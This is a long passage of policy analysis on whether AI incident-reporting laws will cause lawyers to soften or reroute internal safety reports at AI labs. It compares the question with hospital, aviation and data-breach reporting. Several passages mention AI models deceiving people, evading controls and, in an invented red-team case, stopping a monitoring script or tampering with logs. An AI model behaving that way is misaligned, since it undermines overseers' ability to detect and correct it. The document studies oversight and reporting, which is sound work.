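Even if skeptics are right that few flags are reportable, the law may change many more. Suppose staff at one developer write 5,000 flags a year, of which a careful lawyer would find three reportable. An engineer can't be expected to judge from a log whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased", so the company tells staff to call the legal team whenever a model seems to have deceived someone or evaded a control. That happens 150 times a year, so the instruction affects fifty times as many flags as are legally reportable.

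That is only 3 percent of all flags, but they include many that the safety team most needs to read. Whether the instruction helps depends on whether staff file the ticket or call the lawyer first. If they have to file the ticket and then call, the company learns about more potentially serious failures and loses nothing. If they have to call before they write anything, the lawyer can shape the first account. The statutes don't specify which order companies should use.

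The duties may also widen soon. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of Kolt and colleagues' paper, among the four members of the state panel. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. Even if the prediction that the current laws will change little is correct, new legislation could make it out of date within a year.

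### What evidence could decide

Counting the reports that companies send to the state won't do much to show which of the three positions is right, because the count could be low either because lawyers filter the reports or because the duty covers few incidents. Records from inside a developer would be more useful, since we would expect them to differ depending on which position is right.

| Question | If lawyers filter reports | If the duties strengthen reporting | If little changes |
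|---|---|---|---|
| Do staff write up more or fewer of the apparent deceptions that automated monitors log? | Fewer | More | About as many as before |
| Do flags still say what the writer thinks happened? | Less often once a duty applies | At least as often | Any change follows lawsuits, leaks or a share offering |
| Who reads the first written account? | Counsel, before most engineers | The safety team, with counsel told at the same time | The same people as before |
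| How long does it take to decide whether an event is reportable? | Longer, or nobody records a decision | Less time, especially under a 72-hour deadline | Less time only for the few events near a trigger |
| What happens to flags that could never be reportable? | They become more guarded too | Staff deal with them faster | Nothing |
| Who first discovers serious incidents? | More often outsiders | More often the company, through internal flags | No clear shift |

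A reporting law could have mixed effects at a single developer. Staff might decide within a day whether an event is reportable, down from three weeks, while red-teamers stop writing that a model's behavior looks deliberate. The company would then be better at meeting deadlines, but its engineers would have less information about failures.

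## What happened to internal reporting in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals and airlines have had to report incidents to outside bodies for decades, so their experience offers some evidence on whether such a duty changes what staff tell their own employer. AI policy papers often draw on both fields, but usually to design reporting to governments. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws lessons from health care and transportation but leaves out companies' internal records, such as bug trackers and help desk tickets.

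After outsiders gained a right to be told about failures, or to read the files on them, staff might have reported more to their employer, reported less, or worded their reports differently. Hardly anyone has measured this directly. Some researchers asked managers what they expected to happen, and others counted reports without a comparison group.

### What hospital executives expected

The most direct support for the filtering argument comes from a survey of hospital executives reported in *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005). The survey, conducted in 2002 and 2003, covered chief executives and chief operating officers at randomly selected hospitals in six US states, and 203 of 320 hospitals responded. Of those who answered, 69 percent thought a mandatory, nonconfidential state system would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own system,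 79 percent thought it would encourage lawsuits, and 73 percent expected it to have no effect on patient safety or to harm it.

These are executives' predictions about their staff, and the survey did not count internal reports. The question also combined a duty to report with a lack of confidentiality, so the answers don't show whether executives feared the duty itself or only the publicity. Hospital leaders also have an interest in the answer, since their institutions pay when patients sue. In a passage quoted in *Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders*, Weissman and colleagues acknowledged that leaders "have their own institutional biases" and wrote that hospitals may become more accepting of transparency once they are used to it.

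Hospital leaders' answers varied with their state's reporting rules. According to HealthDay, Massachusetts and Colorado had mandatory reporting with some public disclosure, Pennsylvania and Florida had mandatory but confidential reporting, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system. In the two states with public disclosure, 22 percent of leaders were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4 to 6 percent elsewhere. Experience with disclosure may have made them less afraid of it, or those states may have been able to pass disclosure laws because their hospitals minded less to begin with. However, leaders in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than leaders in states with public ones, according to Relias Media's *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*.

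Weissman and colleagues also asked hospital leaders how their hospitals would respond to hypothetical errors. More than 90 percent said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state. Far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor injury, even when they would have told the patient.

### What hospitals actually reported

Counts by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) suggest that the promise about serious injuries was optimistic. Physicians working for the inspector general looked for harm caused by medical care in the records of 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008. The patients were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) then compared the harm they found with each state's reporting rules and the hospitals' reports. The office's *Hospitals Reported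 Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) did a similar comparison for patients from October 2018, but it followed only events that hospitals had already captured in their own systems, and it also covered reports required under federal Medicare programs.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found in their records | 293 | 299 |
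| Events that the office checked against reporting rules | All 293 | The 94 that hospitals had captured |
| Events that hospitals had to report | 35 | 15 |
| Of those, events in the hospital's own system | 4 | 15 |
| Of those, events that the hospital reported as required | 3 | 5 |

In the 2008 sample, hospitals had internal records of four of the 35 reportable events, and they reported three of those four. Six of the unreported events contributed to a patient's death. Staff had usually treated the patient for the problem, such as bleeding or an infection, but HHS OIG concluded that they hadn't recognized it as a reportable event. This differs from the failure the filtering argument predicts, in which lawyers soften internal reports, because staff never wrote reports of these events. However, a file review can't establish why they didn't, and some staff may have recognized the event and kept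 quiet.

The 2018 sample gives more support to the filtering argument. Hospitals knew about all 15 events but failed to report ten. They reported only one of the eight events that they were required to report to states, and two of the seven they left out had contributed to deaths. HHS OIG thinks confusion about the criteria was a likely cause. At one hospital, staff didn't report an intestinal infection because they believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The staff's judgment spared the hospital a report, and its records would look the same whether the mistake was honest or self-serving. The same problem would arise if counsel at an AI lab decided that a model had been "under test".

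Neither study compared hospitals before and after a reporting duty took effect, but the 2008 data allow a crude comparison. Staff had recorded 4 of the 35 reportable events internally, or 11 percent, while an earlier study by the same office found that they had recorded 14 percent of all harm events. The first figure should probably have been higher than the second if the duty had made staff much more alert, and lower if it had silenced them. However, the sample is far too small to distinguish 11 from 14 percent, and serious events differ from minor ones in other ways.

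Even in Pennsylvania, which required hospitals to report events of every severity, hospitals left most of their events unreported. All three reports in the 2008 sample came from that state.

Hospitals missed 86 percent of patient harm events in 2008 and about half in 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and its predecessor. But the earlier study counted only incident reporting systems, while the later one counted every kind of surveillance. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54 percent) or through real-time patient monitoring (40 percent), according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The improvement may therefore have little to do with how candid nurses and doctors were. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary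 ones. Of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, hospitals had investigated 17 for possible contributing factors.

### Florida opens the files

Florida provides the closest match to legal filtering. For about two decades, the state protected hospitals' internal quality reviews from patients and their lawyers. Then, in November 2004, voters approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution, which gives patients a right to see any record about an "adverse medical incident". The term includes near misses, which are mistakes that could have injured someone but didn't.

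Barach (2005), then an associate dean for patient safety at the University of Miami's medical school, described the effects a year later in *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation*. He wrote that reporting had started to decline, that hospitals had stopped or sanitized the conferences where doctors review deaths and complications, and that many presenters now used fictitious data. In many organizations, managers were telling doctors and nurses not to discuss an adverse event among themselves without a lawyer present, and not to write down anything that could help someone sue. Many teaching hospitals kept medical students out of meetings about such events.

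If this account is accurate, it describes almost every form of filtering that people fear at AI labs. But it is an opinion article with no counts, and Barach himself calls the evidence on the conferences anecdotal. His employer also had a large stake, since it paid more than $40 million in malpractice premiums and payouts in 2004. On the same day, voters also passed Amendment 8, which called for doctors to lose their licenses after three malpractice findings. That gave individual doctors a separate reason to keep quiet.

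Florida hospitals already had to report serious incidents to a state agency, and the state had kept those reports confidential. Patients and their lawyers then gained the right to read hospitals' internal documents. Barach blames this new right and doesn't mention the older duty to report. This suggests that litigation discovery would put more pressure on AI labs than a duty to report would.

Congress responded to the general problem in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act. A hospital can send reports about errors to an approved outside body, called a patient safety organization, which analyzes them and gives advice. Material that the hospital prepares for this purpose and sends to the organization is privileged. Courts and regulators cannot demand it, with limited exceptions, and nobody can use it as evidence in a civil case against the hospital.

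In Florida the two laws conflicted. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017, in *Charles*, that the federal privilege doesn't cover incident reports that state law requires a hospital to create (Nordby, 2022). The hospital in that case had put the reports in its protected system but had never sent them to a patient safety organization. In *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (Nordby, 2022), an appeal court protected an internal report on a newborn with breathing difficulties, later diagnosed with cerebral palsy, because the hospital had sent the report to its patient safety organization and state law didn't require it to report the event. The court also asked the state supreme court to consider the question. A federal appeals court later ruled for another Florida hospital group (Brasher, 2024), holding that the trial judge had wrongly required the group to prove that it kept its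 files for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a patient safety organization.

In the two state cases, whether a hospital had a legal duty to report an event helped decide whether it could keep its internal report private. A patient's lawyer could read the report if the event was reportable. This gives hospitals a reason, besides avoiding the work of filing, to classify borderline events as not reportable. Neither court found that a hospital had done this. AI developers in the United States have no comparable privilege to lose, so this incentive doesn't yet apply to them, but it could if legislators copied the federal act without addressing mandatory reports.

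HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that some hospitals still don't trust the privilege, though strong, to hold up in court, and that this makes some staff less willing to report events to a patient safety organization. The office interviewed five such organizations, four hospitals and a few experts, so it can't say how common the reluctance is. Conversely, experts at one patient advocacy group worried that hospitals may submit a report solely to keep it from the patient. The office didn't establish whether that happens.

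### Denmark protects the people who must report

Since 2001, Danish law has required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents and protected those who do. Controllers who report within 72 hours can't be punished, except in cases such as deliberate harm or gross negligence, and their reports stay confidential. Peter Nørbjerg, an investigator at Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, told a conference in 2003 that controllers had filed about 15 reports in the year before the system opened and more than 900 in its first year. More traffic can't explain a rise of that size. But the duty, the immunity, the confidentiality and Naviair's campaign to win controllers over all began at about the same time, and Naviair counted its own reports. The figures therefore can't establish how much the duty contributed, though they make it hard to argue that a duty always discourages people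 from reporting.

Denmark took a similar approach in health care in 2004. Hospital staff have to report adverse events, and neither their employer nor the authorities may discipline them because of a report. Staff filed nearly 6,000 reports in the first year, but there is no comparable national count from before 2004. The annual total later passed 100,000, though much of that growth came from extending the duty to general practitioners and municipal care.

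### Confidential reports in American aviation

American pilots, controllers and mechanics can report voluntarily to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 because aviation workers didn't trust their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to collect the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person filed within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system received several thousand reports a year at first and now receives more than 100,000. These counts fit the idea that protected staff are willing to report, but there was no similar unprotected group to compare them with. Air traffic also grew over those decades, filing became easier, and some pilots presumably file mainly to get the waiver. The Aviation Safety Action Programs that airlines have run since the 1990s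 are a better comparison for internal reporting, because employees report to their own airline. A committee of the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides how to respond. In 2008 the pilots' program at American Airlines lapsed because the union and the company couldn't agree on when a report could lead to discipline.

### England's duty to tell patients

Since November 2014, hospital trusts in England have had a legal duty of candour. If an unintended incident causes a patient at least moderate harm, the trust must tell the patient, apologize and follow up in writing. The National Health Service's incident database, which collects reports that staff have mostly filed inside their own hospitals, received roughly 1.4 million reports a year before the duty and about 2 million by the end of the decade. But the number had already been rising for years, and regulators were telling trusts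 that low reporting was a bad sign. A trust can also avoid the duty by grading a moderate injury as "low" harm, and the total number of reports wouldn't show whether staff had begun to do this. The penalties have also been small. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined the Plymouth hospital trust £1,600 plus costs.

### Why more reports need not mean more incidents

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many of them staff notice, and how many of those they write up, so the Danish and English counts aren't enough on their own to conclude that safety got worse.

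Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harm events a year and records 14 percent of them, the American rate in 2008, which gives it 140 reports. A few years later, better care has cut the number of events to 900, and the hospital records half of them. It now has 450 reports, more than three times as many, although fewer patients come to harm. If lawyers then frightened staff into recording only 10 percent, the count would drop to 90, and the hospital would look safer than ever even though it still had 900 harm events a year.

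A count of errors is much more useful alongside a measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, and American air traffic control had both. The FAA introduced a nonpunitive reporting program for controllers in 2008, and recorded controller errors rose by 53 percent between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years. The agency attributed this mainly to better reporting. But the Transportation Department's inspector general pointed out that errors had also risen by 39 percent at the centers where software had been detecting them automatically for years, so part of the increase was probably real.

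The same caution applies to AI labs. If a developer's staff filed twice as many internal reports about deceptive models in 2027 as in 2025, the models might be worse, the tests might be better, or the staff might be more willing to report. The developer would also be running many more agents by then and testing them for longer.

### What is different at an AI lab

Hospital staff who report an error have often made it themselves. *The Effective Strategies to Avoid Medication Errors and Improving Reporting Systems*, a review article, puts the share of nurses who fail to report incidents at around 16 to 20 percent and attributes this to fear of dismissal. In interviews for *Exploration of Nurses’ Knowledge, Attitudes, and Perceived Barriers towards Medication Error Reporting*, nurses at one hospital said they would definitely report their own errors if nobody scolded them. The red-teamer in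 the monitor case had done nothing wrong, and finding a failure may help her career, so she is less likely to withhold a report for fear of blame. The engineer who gave the model too many permissions, however, is in much the same position as a nurse who has made an error.

Legal exposure at a lab falls mainly on the company, which makes lawyers more likely to filter reports. Hospitals have the same problem, so Florida seems a better guide to AI labs than Danish air traffic control. The Florida comparison probably exaggerates the pressure in one respect, though. A harm event in a hospital involves an injured patient, who may well hire a lawyer. Most failures that red teams find have hurt nobody, so there is no obvious plaintiff unless a similar failure later causes harm outside the lab.

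Labs also have automatic logs, which make it harder to conceal an event. A nurse who gives the wrong dose and tells nobody may leave no trace, but when a model runs a command, the system usually records it, unless the model has tampered with the log. If someone wrote that "the monitor stopped", a colleague could open the log and find the command. This makes crude filtering of facts less likely than in a hospital, at least where people keep the logs and read them.

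But a log doesn't contain anyone's judgment. In the hospitals that HHS OIG studied, monitoring and record reviews helped find events, but few of those events led to an investigation. A lab can likewise discourage sentences such as "it looks deliberate" while keeping every log intact. Automatic records probably shift filtering from the facts of an event to people's interpretations of it. Logs may even make this easier for a manager to justify, since the manager can say that all the facts are available to anyone who looks.

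Anonymity is harder to provide at an AI lab than in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report, without removing the useful details, because thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft into the same airports. A lab's red team might have eight members, only one of whom tested a certain unreleased model on a given night. Her colleagues would recognize her report even without her name on it. The risk of being recognized makes staff more likely to leave things out of anonymous reports, particularly criticism of a manager's decision. It has little effect on ordinary tickets, which carry the writer's name anyway.

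No public body licenses AI researchers, so a red-teamer should be less afraid of reporting than a pilot or doctor, who may lose the right to work by admitting a mistake. But licensed professionals also have duties that don't come from their employer, and pilots have unions that negotiate how airlines may use reports. In the monitor case, probably only the lawyer has a professional license at stake. An engineer who disagrees with legal advice about how to word a ticket can't point to a professional code that requires her to write it plainly. On balance, the lack of licensing probably makes company-led filtering more likely, although the engineer can usually find another job more easily than a doctor who has lost a license.

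Florida's health agency can also inspect a hospital's internal incident reports on request during working hours, according to Nordby. California's emergency office has no such power over AI developers. A hospital manager who softens reports risks an inspector comparing them with patients' charts. At a lab in California, a similar check would normally require a subpoena or a lawsuit, so a company that filters its reports is less likely to be caught.

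Reportable events are also likely to be rarer at AI labs than in hospitals. In the 2008 hospital sample, about 12 percent of all harm events nationwide met a state's reporting requirements. At an AI lab, the law is likely to make only a small fraction of one percent of flags reportable. Lawyers have no reason to read most of the flags, so routine ones are less likely to be filtered. The few events near a reporting trigger are more likely to be filtered, because the company can have a senior lawyer spend several days on each one. A hospital with dozens of reportable events a year can't easily do that.

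Because these incidents are rare, staff also get little practice at classifying them. Hospital staff misapplied even well-established definitions, such as published criteria for infections. Nobody has yet reported publicly how an AI developer decided whether a model's deception had "materially increased" catastrophic risk, so the first engineers to face that question will have no earlier cases to compare it with.

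### Immunity for the engineer or for the company

Denmark's sanction-free reporting worked on people who feared punishment for their own mistakes, a lesson that mostly does not carry over to AI labs. The regulator has no power over a red-teamer, so she needs protection from her employer instead, which SB 53 partly provides. Even if she is protected, company lawyers may still edit or reroute her tickets, because the company can be sued over what she wrote. A lab's promise not to punish people is therefore unlikely to produce a rise in reports like the one at Naviair.

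How outsiders can use a report seems to matter more than whether the law requires one. Danish staff reported in large numbers under a legal duty, with assurances that nobody would use the reports against them. In Florida the duty stayed much the same, but one observer, who was informed but not impartial, saw reporting fall once patients' lawyers could read the files. Differences between the two countries in malpractice law, health care and workplace culture could explain some of this. The hospital executives' answers fit the same pattern, since they objected to a system that was both mandatory and public.

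California's AI law falls between the Danish and Florida rules, because it keeps incident reports confidential but doesn't bar their use against the company. If protection against such use matters as much as those two cases suggest, labs in California will face some of the same pressure as Florida hospitals, mainly over failures that could lead to a lawsuit.

In the American hospital counts for 2008, most of the missing reports were missing because nobody had recorded the event internally, so legal protection would not have recovered them. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a monitor whose stoppage appeared in a log that nobody opened, or one that an engineer noticed had stopped and restarted without thinking it worth a ticket.

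## What breach reporting did to cybersecurity investigations

A company that suspects a data breach often calls a lawyer before anyone else. The lawyer then hires outside investigators, decides what they should examine and has a large say in what they write down. Breach investigations are the closest comparison for AI labs because they involve some of the same technology companies and law firms, and similar records such as logs, tickets and test results. Laws have also required American companies to report breaches of personal data since 2003, starting with one in California.

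### How lawyers run breach investigations

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022. The interviewees included 23 lawyers who handle breaches, along with insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how an attacker got in.

None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company's security had been good, so the worst failures tended to be the least documented.

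When lawyers allowed a report, nearly all of them helped draft it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to calling a particular server vulnerable. Such lawyers would have cut phrases like the red-teamer's "it looks deliberate" in the invented case of the model that stopped a monitoring script.

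Many lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. One explained that if investigators list nine fixes and the client makes only three, a plaintiff could use the list after the next breach. But technical staff use such lists to ask management for money, and some advice is hard to give orally. One investigator pointed out that it isn't practical to read out 7,000 network addresses for a client to block.

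The lawyers also limited conversations. Most kept strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, and the employees who knew the systems best often had to leave a call once they had answered questions. One investigator said evidence could disappear while requests for information went back and forth through the lawyers.

Lawyers had some good reasons for this caution. In one case a chief executive decided the attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but time stamps later showed the attack had started before anyone compromised that machine. Several lawyers also complained that investigators' recommendations were boilerplate meant to sell more services, though lawyers also have a commercial interest in running the response.

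Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also didn't measure whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches later. Still, lawyers described these practices openly, and the investigators' accounts largely matched theirs.

### Why judges ordered companies to hand over breach reports

Attorney-client privilege can cover a consultant whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice. A separate rule, work-product protection, covers documents that a lawyer or consultant prepares because a lawsuit is likely. Both depend on why someone wrote the document. That is hard to settle after a breach because the company needs the same findings to fix its network and to defend itself in court.

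In June 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report on a data breach that the bank had tried to withhold. A hacker had stolen the data of 100 million of its customers, and the bank's outside lawyers had directed the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers, who passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and some technical employees. The bank had hired Mandiant before the breach, and it couldn't show that the report would have been much different if nobody had expected a lawsuit.

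The law firm Clark Hill lost a court ruling in January 2021 after hackers stole a client's information. It said its usual security vendor had investigated for business reasons, while another company, Duff & Phelps, had investigated only for its lawyers. The judge found little evidence that the usual vendor's investigation had produced its own findings. Clark Hill had also shared the Duff & Phelps report, which contained security advice, with its IT staff and the FBI.

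In July 2021 a judge in Pennsylvania ruled similarly in a case involving Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores. Outside lawyers had hired the investigators, but the contract described the job as finding out whether someone had gained access to sensitive data. The company's own witness testified that he hadn't had lawsuits in mind when the work began.

In the Capital One and Clark Hill cases, the courts treated how widely a report had been read as evidence of its purpose. A company that lets more of its engineers learn from a report therefore weakens its claim to keep the report from plaintiffs.

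Lawyers responded by making their arrangements look more like legal work. They more often hired investigators with no earlier ties to the client. Those investigators then had to learn the client's network while the attackers might still be inside it. One lawyer now has the law firm alone hire the investigators and recommends that the client pay them from its legal budget.

Other lawyers stopped relying on privilege and went without a written report. One lawyer estimated that investigators had written a report in about 75 percent of cases before the Capital One ruling, but that they now wrote none in at least 75 percent of cases. Plaintiffs won access to three reports, but later plaintiffs will probably have fewer reports to request.

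### Joseph Sullivan and the bug bounty

Uber's handling of a 2016 breach shows how a company can avoid a reporting duty by relabeling an incident. Two hackers stole data on 57 million drivers and passengers and demanded money. According to Fortune's *Ex-Uber security chief accused of covering up hacking* (2020), chief security officer Joseph Sullivan paid them $100,000 in Bitcoin and did not tell the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating an earlier hack at Uber. The company treated the payment as a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report security holes, and had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements.

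Uber's new chief executive told the commission about the breach in November 2017 and fired Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. He was sentenced to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine (Department of Justice, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*). An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025, finding that the bug bounty label and the nondisclosure agreements did not make the conduct legal (Courthouse News, *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025)). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's petition on June 29, 2026, so the convictions stand (*Order List* (2026)).

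Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach from an agency that was already investigating the company's security, not missing a deadline or relying on a debatable reading of a definition. AI developers could find themselves in a similar situation because that agency is now examining their industry too.

Uber avoided prosecution by agreeing to help prosecute Sullivan, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*. An AI lab executive who knows this has a personal reason to want an accurate record of who decided an incident wasn't reportable and why, even if the company would be safer without one.

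### SolarWinds and its engineers' warnings

Attackers linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds, which gave them access to the systems of government agencies and companies. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

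The SEC built much of its case on internal records. Its complaint quoted a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called SolarWinds' remote access arrangements "not very secure". The SEC also used employees' messages and Brown's own presentations to argue that staff knew the security was worse than the company claimed in public. Most of these records were written before SolarWinds discovered the attack, by people describing weaknesses that somebody needed to fix, as red-teamers do in their tickets.

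After the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, industry leaders feared that the agency would "weaponize" honest risk assessments and so discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. This was a prediction, and it does not show whether security chiefs changed what they wrote after the lawsuit.

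In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the SEC's claims but allowed a fraud claim over SolarWinds' public statements about its security. The SEC dropped the rest of the case on November 20, 2025, and can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other matters. Neither defendant lost at trial, but the dismissal gives other companies no assurance that regulators won't use candid internal records against them.

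The surviving claim depended on a gap between what staff wrote and what the company told the public. A company can close that kind of gap by softening its internal assessments or by making its public statements more accurate. AI developers have the same choice under SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Four business days after a decision

A rule the SEC adopted in July 2023 requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than of discovering it. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

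This wording gives companies a reason to decide late. Suppose a security team discovers an intrusion on a Monday and executives decide four weeks later that it is material. The company could disclose it that Friday, 32 days after the discovery, and still meet the four-day deadline. To limit this, the rule requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident, but it doesn't set a maximum number of days.

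It is hard to show that companies have delayed decisions for this reason. A month between discovery and disclosure may mean that executives stalled, or that investigators needed a month to learn what the attackers had taken. Some companies disclosed incidents before deciding whether they were material. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed an intrusion into employees' email a week after detecting it, and said that it had not yet determined whether the financial effect was likely to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different section of the form for such cases. These early filings show that the rule doesn't always slow companies down, but they can't be used to estimate how many other companies postponed the decision.

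An older SEC requirement offers some evidence that reporting duties strengthen internal reporting. Public companies must have procedures that bring relevant information to the people who decide what to disclose. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurance company, almost $500,000 because it lacked them. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but the executives who approved the company's public statement didn't know that the staff had already found it.

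New York's AI law is less open to delay than the SEC rule, because its 72-hour deadline can also start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California's law doesn't define "discovering," so it is harder to tell how much delay it allows. The SEC rule already applies to Google and Meta, and would apply to other developers if they went public. It could cover a theft of model weights, but a model stopping a monitor during a test would not normally count as a cybersecurity incident.

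### Lawsuits or reporting duties?

The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed mostly said they avoided written reports because of lawsuits, and the timing supports them. Companies had been reporting breaches for years when the court ruled against Capital One in 2020. The ruling didn't change what they had to report, but it made a written report more likely to reach a plaintiff, and lawyers say they then commissioned fewer. These recollections, though not counts of reports, suggest that discovery had an effect separate from that of breach reporting requirements.

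Reporting duties also help to produce those lawsuits, because a company that has to tell millions of customers their data was stolen gives some of them a reason to sue. One lawyer would commission a full report only if the attackers had taken no personal information that the client had to disclose, because then no outsider would ever see the report. When the client did have to disclose a theft, this lawyer considered a frank report too risky.

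Insurers spread the habit further by bringing lawyers in early, because lawsuits were among the largest costs of the first kinds of breaches that companies had to report. They did the same for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, although these led to fewer lawsuits. One investigator said that many insurers' emergency numbers connect the caller directly to a law firm.

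Legal duties sometimes lead companies to put more in writing. Some lawyers would ask for a final report if a client was under close regulatory scrutiny, so that the client could show it had responded properly. Another lawyer said that European data protection law and American health privacy law often require companies to document what they found. That lawyer would prepare a separate report for this purpose and withhold the privileged one.

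A reporting duty may also have distorted Uber's records more directly. In 2021 prosecutors alleged that Sullivan had falsified documents to avoid notifying victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Uber CSO Faces New Charge for 2016 Breach*. Prosecutors dropped the related fraud charges before trial, so the jury never ruled on them.

Private lawsuits seem to explain most of the reluctance to write things down, while reporting duties add to it mainly by alerting people who might sue. The interviews aren't enough to estimate each factor's share in numbers.

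### From breached networks to AI labs

That connection should be weaker under SB 53. A breach notice goes to the people whose data the attackers took, but Cal OES keeps incident reports confidential, so a developer could report a model that had deceived it without alerting potential plaintiffs. If someone has died or been injured, the family will often already know about the harm, but they may not know that a model was involved.

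Routine red-team tickets are also more like the tests that companies run before a breach than the investigations that follow one. Courts rarely protect such tests from disclosure. Lawyers supervised the audits that the health insurer Premera completed before its 2015 breach, but a judge refused to protect them because they were normal business work. Yet Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that fear of disclosure affected security work before a breach. Most people they asked thought the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk.

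Lawyers did some filtering even there. One removed "dramatic language" from assessments before the client saw them, and another told a team to leave an alarming assessment as a draft. If AI labs behave similarly, red-teamers will keep testing and filing tickets, perhaps in calmer language, and the larger change will come after an incident has hurt someone. If the model from the monitor case later damaged a water utility, for example, counsel might hire investigators who had never worked with the developer, ask for their findings by phone, and leave the red-teamer out of most of the calls.

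European rules would make it hard to avoid written findings altogether, because a company that follows the Code of Practice has to submit a root cause analysis. As in data protection cases, lawyers could still have engineers write a restrained document for the AI Office and hold the fuller discussion orally or through outside counsel.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish an investigation, which is unusual in a breach response. But METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem, which is close to what breach lawyers try to keep out of writing. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's lawyers asked for that limit.

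The comparison is weakest for in-house lawyers and ordinary employees. Many forensic firms depend on a few law firms for their next job, so they have a strong reason to follow those firms' instructions about what to write. A red-teamer has the same employer as the company's lawyer but doesn't need the lawyer's referrals. Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' general counsel, so their findings offer little evidence about how in-house lawyers influence staff messages before an incident. Google's training of its employees in careful communication is a closer comparison.

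## Google's training on careful communication and its deleted chats

In September 2008 Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo about the company's "significant legal and regulatory matters". He asked them to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics", and announced that Google Talk, its chat program at the time, would be "off the record" by default. Edelman, a longtime critic of Google, quotes the memo and many later court filings in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. Most of the other evidence comes from the Justice Department and other antitrust plaintiffs, who picked the most damaging messages they could find. Google has mostly disputed what the documents mean, not whether they are genuine.

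### What Google taught

Google's "Communicate with Care" training was part of orientation for new employees by 2015. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes the instructions for a sensitive email, which were to put a lawyer in the "to" field, mark the message "Attorney/Client Privileged" and ask the lawyer a question. The presenter's notes said that these steps would make the email privileged. According to the Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022), the notes did not discuss whether the employee needed legal advice.

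Labeling an email privileged could keep it from opponents in a lawsuit, even though copying in a lawyer is not enough to make it privileged. In discovery, a company's own lawyers first decide which documents to withhold, and opponents can't easily challenge a privilege claim about an email they haven't read.

Google gave more specific instructions to the teams that negotiated with phone makers. In December 2016, after the European Commission had opened an investigation into Android, Google told these teams to use the same steps for "any written communication" about two types of contract. It repeated the instruction on September 5, 2019, six days after the Justice Department's first formal demand for documents about search. The timing suggests that investigations prompted at least some of the training.

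Employees also learned to avoid certain words. One wrote, "Let's not talk about markets and market share via email." A vice president said he was adding a lawyer to a thread because his message would contain "trigger words". The department presumes he meant terms such as "leverage", which could suggest that Google was abusing its market power.

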